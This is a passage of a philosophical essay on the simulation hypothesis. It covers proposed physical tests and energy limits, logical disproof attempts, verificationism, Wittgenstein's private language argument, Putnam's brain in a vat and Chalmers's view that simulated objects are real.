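Their simplest test is to leave the detectors on but unplug the cables that carry the results to the recorder. If the bands come back, the hypothesis passes. In another version, the experimenter stores the slit data and the screen data from each of many runs on separate USB drives. Before looking at any of the data, she destroys a randomly chosen half of the slit drives. The hypothesis predicts bands on a screen drive only if she has destroyed the slit drive from the same run.

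Standard quantum theory predicts no bands in either case, because the interaction with the detector alone removes them. According to a reply in the Physics Forums thread *Variations of the Double Slit?*, experimenters have already marked the particles' paths without recording them, and saw no bands. Campbell's prediction differs from the standard one, so an experiment could refute it.

A more elaborate proposal uses pairs of entangled photons, whose measurement results are linked. One photon hits the screen, and its partner arrives up to a minute later at equipment that can either keep or erase the information about which slit the first photon went through. In between, the experimenter sees where the first photon landed and then sets a switch to keep or erase the information. Suppose the hits formed bands whenever she later erased the information, and no bands whenever she kept it. She could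 then keep the information for every photon that landed where a light band should be, and erase it for the rest. The hits with erased information should form light bands, but they would all lie in the dark gaps. Campbell and colleagues conclude that something stranger must happen, and that one possible result would strongly indicate a simulation.

But standard quantum theory already avoids the contradiction. When physicists erase the information, the photons fall into two groups, one with light bands where the other has dark ones. These bands cancel out when the groups are combined, and they appear only when somebody sorts the hits using the results for the partner photons. The full screen therefore looks plain whatever the experimenter does with the switch, so a plain pattern would not be evidence of a simulation.

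Campbell's team raised money on Kickstarter to run some of the tests. IFLScience reported that these were under way at California State Polytechnic University in Pomona, and that an unnamed Canadian university was also involved. *Thomas Warren Campbell*, a Psi Encyclopedia article from an organisation devoted to psychical research, says Campbell's own centre still described the programme as ongoing in April 2026. The article also cites a private message in which David Chartrand, the centre's executive director, reported that seven experiments over three years at Polytechnique Montréal had falsified one version of the hypothesis. It calls this result provisional until it is published.

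The tests assume that the simulators save computation where they can and that conscious observers are players whose choices come from outside the simulation. Such players would be much like biosims. If Ruth were a pure sim, the program would compute her eyes and brain along with the detector, so it is unclear why the detector's result would be computed only when she looked. We would therefore learn little about pure sims even if Campbell's predictions clearly failed.

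### The energy bill

Other physicists argue that a simulation of our universe would take too much energy to run. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) uses the links between information and energy to estimate the energy or power needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, or a low-resolution Earth consistent with observations of high-energy neutrinos. He concludes that the requirement is astronomically large or incompatible with physics in every case.

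A rough calculation of this general kind shows how the numbers get so large. (It is an illustration, not Vazza's own estimate.) The most information that physics allows in a sphere of radius R containing energy E is:

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

Here c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the Earth, counting its mass as energy, I is about 10⁷⁵ bits. A computer at temperature T needs at least kT ln 2 of energy to erase one bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At the temperature of empty space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, overwriting 10⁷⁵ bits once would take about 2.5 × 10⁵² joules. The simulators would have to convert the entire mass of more than 100,000 suns into energy to do this.

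However, c, ħ and k are constants of our physics, and the simulators may have different ones. Vazza accepts this and concludes only that no universe with the same properties as ours could simulate ours. He says that universes with very different physics could produce some version of it.

The amount of detail simulated matters as much as the physical constants. Bostrom's simulators compute brains and fill in the rest when somebody looks, which takes far less than 10⁷⁵ bits. Vazza's low-resolution case seems meant to answer this. High-energy neutrinos can pass through the Earth, so simulators who left its inside blank would still have to get the detectors' readings right. But perhaps they could make up plausible readings without computing each neutrino's path. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. Simulism, in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong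 Simulation Hypothesis*, calls Vazza's paper technically impressive but says it does not address Bostrom's basic premise.

Aaronson thinks size is also a problem for Bostrom's argument. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, he points out that our descendants' computers would have to fit inside our universe, so the universes they simulated would presumably be smaller than ours. By the same reasoning, anyone simulating us probably lives in a universe bigger than the one we see, and so is not our descendant. Aaronson grants that simulators could avoid this by rendering distant galaxies crudely, but thinks the argument then loses its simplicity.

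News outlets reported an earlier disproof in 2017, after the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin studied a quantum effect in certain materials. According to Vidal and colleagues, the result was that simulating the effect on a classical computer would be exponentially difficult. That is some evidence against simulators who have only classical computers and simulate such materials in full, but simulators might have quantum computers or something better. In the full title of his response, *Because you asked*, Aaronson says that the simulation hypothesis has not been falsified and remains unfalsifiable.

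### A disproof from logic

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make a much stronger claim, that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible. UBC Okanagan, the campus where Faizal works, announced in 2025 that the research "debunks" the idea. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a final theory of physics is a formal system, and that space and time are among the things it has to derive from its axioms.
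2. The theory is consistent and includes arithmetic. By Gödel's first theorem, some statements in its language are true but unprovable in it. Faizal and colleagues take these to correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
3. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, the theory cannot define truth for its own language.
4. By a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's, statements above a certain complexity are undecidable in the theory.
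5. Reality nevertheless settles all these facts. So a complete account of it needs something non-algorithmic, meaning something that no mechanical procedure can reproduce. Faizal and colleagues add an external "truth predicate" that marks the unprovable truths as true.
6. A computer can run only algorithms, so no computer could produce our universe.

Step 4 misstates Chaitin's theorem, which is that a theory cannot prove any particular string of digits to be more complex than a certain limit. Complex statements can still be easy to prove. For example, if *n* is a number with a trillion patternless digits, "*n* = *n*" is an extremely complex statement, but any theory of arithmetic can prove it.

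The main problem is in the last two steps. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they confuse what a theory can prove with what a program can do. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell is dead. Patterns on this grid can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. But a laptop can still run the game, because each step only requires counting live neighbours.

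Somebody could also build a pattern that searches all the proofs in a theory of arithmetic for a contradiction and settles down only if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the pattern will never settle down, but by Gödel's second theorem the theory cannot prove this. "This pattern never settles down" would then be the kind of unprovable truth that Faizal and colleagues have in mind, yet an ordinary computer with enough memory could keep the pattern going.

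To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would need to show that the universe's evolution from one moment to the next requires solving an undecidable problem. Redden calls this hypercomputation and says there is no evidence that it occurs. Faizal and colleagues cite real results about undecidable questions in physics, such as the proof that no algorithm can decide for every quantum material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But that result concerns idealised materials of unlimited size, and a computer could in principle calculate the energy levels of any finite piece.

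In 2026 the same journal published an exchange about the paper, but the exchange does not address this objection. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, praised the argument as brave and original. He worried only that readers might think human minds supplied the non-algorithmic ingredient, which he suggested was a "consciousness-like" understanding at a level beneath space and time. Faizal and colleagues (2026) largely agreed in their reply, but stressed that unprovable truths are realised in nature whether or not anyone recognises them, just as solutions to Einstein's equations are. They also said that the truth predicate is consciousness-like only in its structure and has no brain or body.

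The reply makes the position clearer but does not fix the argument. Unprovable truths may well be realised in nature, but they are also realised in the Game of Life. According to the reply, reality must either include non-algorithmic truths or be inconsistent, but a simulated reality could include such truths and still be consistent.

Aaronson doubts that physics is uncomputable, but thinks that even if it were, we could still be in a simulation, because the simulators' universe might have uncomputable physics too. He asks, "What, after all, is the halting problem to God?", referring to the problem of working out whether a given program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can solve in general. So if our physics is uncomputable, any simulators we have must be using something more powerful than an ordinary computer.

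### Whether we could be simulating ourselves

Vidal and colleagues cite David Wolpert, a physicist who works on the theory of computation, for the possibility that our simulators are our own future selves. In 2024 Wolpert proved that it is mathematically possible for us to live in a simulation that we are running ourselves. He assumed that a computer can calculate how our universe develops (one form of the physical Church–Turing thesis) and that our universe can contain such a computer.

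Wolpert used Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem to answer the objection that the computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on, which seems to require a program longer than itself. The theorem implies that a program can obtain its own complete text and compute with it, so a short program can describe a universe that contains a computer running that same program. There would then be two identical copies of us, and Wolpert thinks it is meaningless to ask which of them is really us. The question might be meaningful, though, if Lewis's two gods can know every fact about their world without knowing which god each of them is.

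Practical limits remain despite this result. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that a simulation cannot develop in exactly the same way as the part of the universe it simulates, because of limits on what can be predicted from inside. It could not run ahead of events, for example, because a computer that could always predict its own next output could be programmed to give a different one, which is a contradiction. A self-simulation would therefore have to lag behind the original, and it would need more and more memory as it ran. A universe with finite memory could not sustain this forever, so Aaronson's point about size still holds for ordinary computers.

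Wolpert also applied Rice's theorem, which states, roughly, that for any nontrivial question about what programs compute, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. Suppose the simulators gave Ruth a program and said it was the source code of her universe. No general method could check every such claim, but she might be able to check this one by using the program to predict the result of an experiment.

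### Which versions are testable

Some versions of the simulation hypothesis could be supported by observation but not refuted, or refuted but not supported.

| Version | Could an observation support it? | Could an observation count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect simulation on an unknown kind of computer | No | No |
| A perfect simulation on an ordinary computer | Hardly | Yes, if physics turned out to be uncomputable |
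| A simulation on a cubic grid with a stated spacing | Yes | Yes |
| A simulation rendered only for outside players | Yes | Yes |
| A fully detailed simulation in a universe with our physics | Hardly | Yes, if the energy estimates are right |
| An imperfect simulation of some kind or other | Yes | Only weakly |

The last row covers most of what people mean when they wonder whether they are in a simulation. The simulators could announce themselves, but if they never do, we can always suppose that their grid is finer or their repairs quicker than we thought.

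Even uncomputable physics would be hard to establish. Suppose Ruth found a rock that seemed to solve the halting problem, glowing whenever she described a program that would eventually stop. She could test it on a million programs whose behaviour she already knew, and it might be right every time. But an ordinary computer could do the same by storing the million correct answers in a list. Any finite set of observations could be produced by some program, so the rock would be strong evidence, but not proof, that her world wasn't running on an ordinary computer.

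## Whether a claim that cannot be checked still says something

No observation made inside a perfect simulation could distinguish it from an unsimulated world. Some philosophers would conclude that the sentence "we are in a perfect simulation" is meaningless. The same reasoning could suggest that "I am conscious" is meaningless too, since no public test seems able to establish it.

### The verificationist test

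The logical positivists held that a sentence has factual content only if some possible observation would count for or against it. They exempted truths of logic and definitions, which make no claim about the world. In 1928 Carnap gave the example of two geographers who travel to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. One is a realist and the other an idealist, who thinks mountains exist only in minds. They will agree on whether the mountain is there and how high it is, and disagree only about whether it is "real" in some further sense. Carnap thought this dispute had no factual content because no observation could count for either side.

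In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer applied the test to a claim very close to the simulation hypothesis. He argued that no observation could tend to show that the whole world of the senses is unreal, so calling it unreal is nonsense. The observation only had to be possible in principle. Nobody had seen the far side of the Moon in 1936, but Ayer counted "there are mountains on the far side of the Moon" as meaningful because people knew how they would check it. A perfect simulation is different because better instruments would not help Ruth detect it.

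In *The Virtual isn't Real*, Champagne (2024) complains that the simulation hypothesis seems plausible largely because its defenders can answer almost any objection by imagining a more sophisticated simulation. This is a fair reason to distrust the hypothesis, but a claim with very little support can still mean something.

Verificationism also faces the well-known objection that it fails its own test, because no observation seems to bear on the principle itself. Ayer answered that the principle was a definition of one kind of meaning, but someone who thinks the simulation hypothesis makes sense can reject that definition.

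It is also surprisingly hard to state the principle so that it excludes anything. On Ayer's first version, a sentence passes if, together with other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply alone. Let N be "we are in a perfect simulation" and let O be "the kettle is hot":

N; if N then O; therefore O

The second premise doesn't imply O by itself, so N passes, and so would any other sentence. Ayer revised the definition in 1946. In 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that if there are three suitably independent observation sentences, then for any sentence, either it or its negation passes the new version.

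The most direct objection is that the simulators could check the claim. A programmer can see that a computer is running Ruth, so the programmer's sentence "Ruth is in a simulation" passes the verificationist test. If only Ruth's observations count when she speaks, her sentence "I am in a simulation" is meaningless, even though it is about the same woman and the same computer. Chalmers notes a similar result for the evil demon in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*. Verificationists would have to say that we can truly call other people the demon's victims, but that the victims cannot truly say it of themselves. They could avoid this by counting anyone's observations, but then the simulation hypothesis would be meaningful.

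### An illusion nobody can discover

O. K. Bouwsma reached a conclusion much like Ayer's by telling a story. In his 1949 article "Descartes' Evil Genius", the genius first turns the whole world into paper, including flowers and Tom's girlfriend, Milly. Tom finds out because he can tell paper from flowers. The genius then destroys everything and arranges for Tom to see, smell and touch the world exactly as before.

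This time Tom notices nothing, so the genius has to explain the trick. *Bouwsma* (2019), a blog post that quotes the story at length, includes the scene in which the genius puts the flowers in front of a mirror. The genius calls the reflection a thin illusion, because Tom can see it but can't smell or touch it. He calls the flowers themselves a thick illusion, which only he can detect, using an extra sense called "cerpicio". Tom replies, "You do not mean by illusion what we mean," and insists that what people mean by flowers is still there.

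Bouwsma concluded that the genius had deceived nobody, because people use the word "illusion" only for things they could find out about. Chalmers thinks that ordinary speakers can make perfect sense of an illusion that nobody could discover. He seems to be right, since we understood what the genius had done to Tom as soon as we read the story, even though we don't have cerpicio either. Tom's remark about the word "flowers" is harder to answer, and Hilary Putnam later based an argument on a similar idea.

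### Testing "I am conscious"

The verificationist test gives almost opposite results for the two claims, depending on whose observations count:

| Claim | Can Ruth check it? | Can her colleague? | Could simulators outside her world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are in a perfect simulation" | No | No | Yes |
| "I am conscious", said by Ruth | Yes | No | No |

Neither the colleague nor the simulators can check the second claim because, as *Locating Consciousness* (2019) points out, nobody can see a pain by looking into a brain, at any magnification.

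Ayer's early view was similarly divided. He held that a conscious person differs from an unconscious machine only in observable behaviour, so it would be empty to suggest that Ruth might be a zombie. But he didn't treat a person's statements about their own experience as statements about behaviour. This implies that when the colleague says "you have a headache" and Ruth says "yes, I do", he is talking about her behaviour and she is talking about a feeling. Ayer later gave up this account.

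A stricter verificationist might say that a claim is meaningful only if observations could count against it as well as for it. "My head hurts" meets this requirement because Ruth could notice that the pain had stopped, but "I am conscious" does not, because she can never observe that she is not conscious. Yet "My head hurts" implies "I am conscious", and it would be very odd if a meaningful sentence implied a meaningless one.

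### Wittgenstein's diary

Ludwig Wittgenstein would have questioned whether Ruth checks anything when she attends to her headache. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asked whether there could be a language whose words refer to sensations only the speaker can know about.

Suppose that on Monday Ruth feels a peculiar fizzing that has no outward signs. She concentrates on it, writes "S" in her diary, and resolves to write "S" whenever it comes back. On Thursday she writes "S" again. To know whether she is using the sign correctly, she would have to compare Thursday's sensation with Monday's, but she has only a memory of Monday's. She could try to check that memory against another memory. Wittgenstein compared this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. Whatever seems right to Ruth will be right, so he concluded that we can't talk about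 "right" here at all.

Suppose she then discovers that her blood pressure rises whenever she writes "S". The sign now has a use, because she can predict the reading without an instrument. But it no longer matters whether she recognised the sensation correctly, as long as the prediction works.

Wittgenstein also imagined that everyone has a box, calls what is in it a "beetle", and can't look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, and some might be empty. He argued that if people can still use the word "beetle" with one another, the word doesn't name the thing in the box. A zombie would be a person with an empty box, and zombie Ruth uses the word "pain" exactly as Ruth does.

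Wittgenstein suggested that a child learns to say "it hurts" in place of crying, so the sentence expresses pain rather than reporting a private discovery. He was not denying that people have pains. But he found it strange for someone to announce "I have consciousness", and asked whom they would be informing.

Ayer replied in 1954 that public checks also depend on recognition. Ruth has to recognise the numbers on the timetable if she looks up a train time, or her colleague's words if she asks him. If every act of recognition needed a further check, nobody could finish checking anything. Wittgenstein's defenders answer that the problem lies in what Ruth did on Monday, not in her memory of it. What she did never settled what would count as the same sensation, for example whether a slightly duller fizzing would be S.

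Judith Jarvis Thomson objected in the 1960s that the argument relies on verificationism. It seems to move from "nobody could find out whether Ruth used the sign correctly" to "there is no fact about whether she did". If Thomson is right, the argument can't independently support verificationism.

Even if the argument works, it does little to show that "I am in pain" is meaningless, because Ruth could have learned the word "pain" from other people without needing them to confirm that she is in pain. A follower of Wittgenstein would have a stronger case against the bare thought "I am feeling *this*", because Ruth might mean the throbbing, its location or its strength. She can clarify which one she means, but only in words she shares with others.

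### Putnam's brain in a vat

Putnam argued in 1981 that if we were brains in vats, we could not even think that we were. He imagined a universe that has never contained any thinking creatures except brains in vats, which a supercomputer supplies with experiences just like ours. The argument depends on a theory of reference, which is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. If an ant happened to trace a line in the sand that looked like Winston Churchill, Putnam said, the line would not depict Churchill, because the ant has never had anything to do with him. He thought words were similar:

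1. A person's word "tree" refers to trees only if there is a suitable causal connection between trees and her use of the word.
2. A lifelong brain in a vat has no such connection with real brains or vats.
3. So its words "brain in a vat" don't refer to brains in vats. They may refer to brains in vats within the computer-generated image, to electrical impulses, or to features of the program.
4. The brain is none of these things. In the image, for example, it has a body and walks about.
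5. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is false.
6. If we are not brains in vats, the same sentence is false when we think it.
7. So the sentence is false whoever thinks it.

This doesn't yet establish that Ruth is not a brain in a vat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains the problem, which Anthony Brueckner pointed out in 1986. Ruth can conclude that her sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true, but if she is in a vat, the sentence means something else. She is like someone who doesn't speak Finnish but has learned from a reliable friend that a certain Finnish sentence is true. To conclude from her sentence that she is not a brain in a vat, she has to assume that she is speaking ordinary English, which only people outside the vat speak.

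Ted Warfield tried to avoid this by starting from thoughts instead of sentences. He argued that he thinks water is wet, that no brain in a vat in an otherwise empty world can think that, and that he is therefore not such a brain. But if thoughts depend on the environment, it is doubtful that Ruth can tell which thoughts she has without knowing something about her environment. The encyclopedia gives the example of Garrison, who thinks that Donald is clueless. On some theories, nobody can have that thought unless Donald exists. If Garrison could know by reflection alone that he had it, he could deduce that Donald exists without investigating the world, which is absurd.

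Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, rejects the common complaint that Putnam's theory would prevent people from knowing what their own words mean. If Ludwig is right, Ruth may know more about what her words mean than Brueckner's objection suggests. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, it is far from clear what the argument proves.

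One version of Putnam's argument seems to work against a particular kind of sceptic. This sceptic argues that Ruth knows that having a body would rule out being a brain in a vat, but doesn't know that she isn't one, and so doesn't know that she has a body. Ruth needs the concept of a brain in a vat to know the first premise. If Putnam's theory is correct, no lifelong brain in a vat has that concept, so she can conclude that she isn't one. She isn't begging the question, because the sceptic's own premise implies that she has the concept.

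### Recent arrivals, programmers and pain

Putnam's argument does not apply to a brain that scientists put in a vat last night. It learned the word "brain" from people who had dealings with brains, so it can truly think "I am a brain in a vat". Bouwsma's Tom similarly learned the word "flower" from the flowers that the genius later destroyed, so he is probably wrong to say that there are still flowers in the room. *Brains in a Vat* makes the general point that Putnam may have undercut a comprehensive sceptical scenario but says little about partial ones.

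Putnam's argument may not apply to Bostrom's simulations either. Putnam's vats have no designers, but the designers of an ancestor-simulation would have known about real brains and computers and filled the simulation with talk about them. That might connect a sim's word "computer" to the computers outside the simulation.

Another way to avoid the argument is to use more general words. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, compares "brain" to "the Matrix", the name of a particular system in a film. Ruth could not be in that system, since it belongs to a story within her world, but she might still be in *a* matrix, meaning any artificial simulation of a world. Chalmers defines "envatted" just as generally, so that a being is envatted if its cognitive system gets its inputs from such a simulation and sends its outputs there. A lifelong brain in a vat could therefore truly think "I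 am envatted".

Chalmers bases the distinction on Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, in which the lakes of Twin Earth contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. The word "water" refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even when the two people using it are alike inside. Chalmers thinks "experience" doesn't shift in this way, and neither do "friend" or "two".

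"Pain" seems to belong with "experience". If Ruth and a brain in a vat both have a throbbing headache, it would be strange to say that only one of them was in pain, or that the brain's word "pain" referred to a feature of the computer. A conscious simulated Ruth with a headache who said "my head hurts" would then mean what we mean by it, and she would be right. This assumes that the word "pain" gets its reference from the feeling, as acquaintance theorists think.

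Some physicalists would treat "pain" more like "water", as a word for whatever inner state normally causes people to use it. On that view, even zombie Ruth's "I am in pain" might be true in her own language, because her word would refer to some state of her brain, even though she wouldn't feel anything. So Ruth can't prove she is conscious by showing that "I am conscious" must be true whenever she says it, for the same reason Putnam's argument fell short.

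### What tables would consist of

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers argues that a lifelong brain in a vat is not badly deceived. When it thinks "I have a body" or "I am walking outside", it is right. For biosims, he treats the simulation hypothesis as a combination of three claims:

- Computation underlies physics, much as physics underlies chemistry.
- Beings outside our space and time created the physical world.
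- Our minds are outside physical space and time, but interact with things in it.

None of these claims implies that tables don't exist. If physicists discovered that electrons consist of bits, they would have learned something about electrons and wouldn't say that electrons don't exist. Many people believe that a god created the world, and Descartes believed that minds are not in space, but neither belief rules out tables. Chalmers argues that someone who accepts all three claims, and adds that the creators designed the computation as a simulation, has accepted the simulation hypothesis. For pure sims, the third claim isn't needed.

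Putnam also suggested that a brain in a vat might be right to think "there is a tree in front of me", because "tree" might refer to something in the program. Chalmers doesn't rely on this, since a word can have regular causes and still refer to nothing. Chemists once used "phlogiston" in response to real chemical changes, but phlogiston didn't exist.

Chalmers's answer to the objection that a simulated table is not a table depends on who is speaking. If Ruth lives in an unsimulated world, the hands in her colleague's video game are not hands. But if she has always lived in a simulation, she learned the word "hand" from things made of bits, and those things are hands. She would be wrong about them only if she had entered the simulation recently. For example, a person whom scientists connected to a simulation yesterday is not in Las Vegas today, even if he seems to be gambling there.

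If Chalmers is right, the perfect simulation hypothesis is a substantial claim, even though Ruth can't check it. It describes what her table consists of and entails that somebody made her world. On his view it is much less alarming than it sounds, though he allows that other hypotheses would be disastrous if true, such as that all our experiences are random and uncaused and form a regular pattern only by coincidence.

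Gaultier (2023) suggests that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much, because if it makes the ordinary beliefs of a brain in a vat true, it should also make the brain's beliefs about the fundamental nature of reality true. Suppose a simulated physicist believes that particles are fundamental. If "particle" refers to something in her world, perhaps "fundamental" should also get its meaning from her world, which would make her right. But Chalmers wants to say that she would be wrong, because particles would consist of bits. He could reply that "fundamental", like "envatted", is a general word whose meaning doesn't shift, but his whole view would then depend on correctly separating words whose meanings shift from words whose meanings don't.

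### Whether anything digital could be space

Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke think space is the weak point. Ruth's table seems to be a metre from her chair, but whatever corresponds to them in the computer may not be a metre apart. Chalmers replies to both in *The Simulation Hypothesis*.

Horgan holds that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, and that a brain in a vat attributes them to things that don't have them. Chalmers agrees that experience presents a simple, absolute kind of space that a simulation would lack. But he thinks our own world lacks it too, since relativity makes distances depend on how the observer is moving. Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall, just as apples are still red although they don't have the simple, primitive redness that they seem to have. Horgan accepts something like this about colour but not about space, and insists that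 not just any property can count as spatial. Such a strict rule for space alone seems hard to justify.

Peacocke argues against Chalmers's idea that space is whatever plays the role of space. Part of this role is that nearby things affect each other more than distant ones. Peacocke imagines a flat world of sounds in which each sound can change pitch and affects only those close to it in pitch. Pitch then plays much of the role of a third dimension, but it is not a dimension of space.

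Chalmers answers by adding that pitch also causes our experiences of things being nearer or further away along that dimension. He thinks that if we discovered we had always lived in such a world, we would say that one dimension of space consists of pitch. That seems plausible, but it makes his answer depend on experience. In the earlier paper, Chalmers had already said that a computer simulation with nobody connected to it in the right way is just a simulation. So if pure sims feel nothing, it is much less clear that their tables are real.

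### Small, brief and deceptive simulations

Even if a perfect simulation would leave most of Ruth's beliefs true, she might be in one that simulates much less. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, puts the probability that we are simulated at only 0.1 to 1 percent. But if we are, he thinks there is a substantial chance that the simulation contains just one city or began a few minutes ago. If it began a few minutes ago, Ruth may never have had a childhood. To simulate a few dozen people listening to a philosophy talk, he suggests, the simulators wouldn't need to include North America. If somebody in the audience checked the sports news on their phone, the simulators could probably fake it for several minutes.

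Chalmers asks where the memories would come from. If he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel, something had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, and he would probably have noticed if it were a crude model. Simulating everyone that the people in one city have ever talked to would soon require simulating most of the Earth. This is a good objection to a simulated city, but a weaker one to a simulation of one person thinking in a room for five minutes.

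For those, Chalmers relies on counting people. Suppose there are a million simulations of one person each and a single simulation of a billion people. A simulated person is then a thousand times more likely to be in the large one:

1,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 1,000

Schwitzgebel replies that large simulations may take too many resources. Chalmers says he has already allowed for this by assuming a million small simulations for each large one. But nobody knows the real ratio, and if it were a trillion to one, the count would favour the small simulations. Chalmers eventually allows at least a one in ten chance that our simulation is small, if we are in one, so his view is close to Schwitzgebel's.

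This dispute also makes verificationism harder to accept. Ruth may observe nothing today that distinguishes a simulation that began five minutes ago from one that has run since the Big Bang. Yet the ordinary claim "I was once a child" is true only in the second.

In *Illusory world skepticism*, the philosopher Susan Schneider accepts that simulated objects are real but argues that a simulation can still be a deception. She imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora that builds a world with invented laws of nature, a false history and a made-up religion, and fills it with AIs that spread disinformation. Schneider thinks the chance that we live in a deceptive simulation may be below 10 percent but is still too high to dismiss as science fiction.

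Chalmers replies that a simulator can intend to deceive people and fail. Pandora's laws may be nothing like those of her own world, but they are the laws of the world her victims live in, which is the world their beliefs are about. This reply covers beliefs about laws but not beliefs about history. If Pandora gave people records of wars that never took place, their beliefs about those wars would be false, just as Ruth would be wrong about her childhood in a simulation that began five minutes ago. Chalmers accepts that simulators could deceive us about many particular things, but doubts that they could deceive us about everything.

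Chalmers is more worried by Grace Helton's suggestion that Ruth might be the only person in her simulation with a mind. Simulators might prefer this for ethical reasons, since nobody else would suffer. Counting conscious people again makes it less likely that Ruth is in such a simulation, but Chalmers agrees that it would be very bad if she were. His argument that simulated tables are real doesn't extend to other people's feelings. He thinks that the right structure is enough to make something a table, but that reasoning from structure can't rule out that someone is a zombie.
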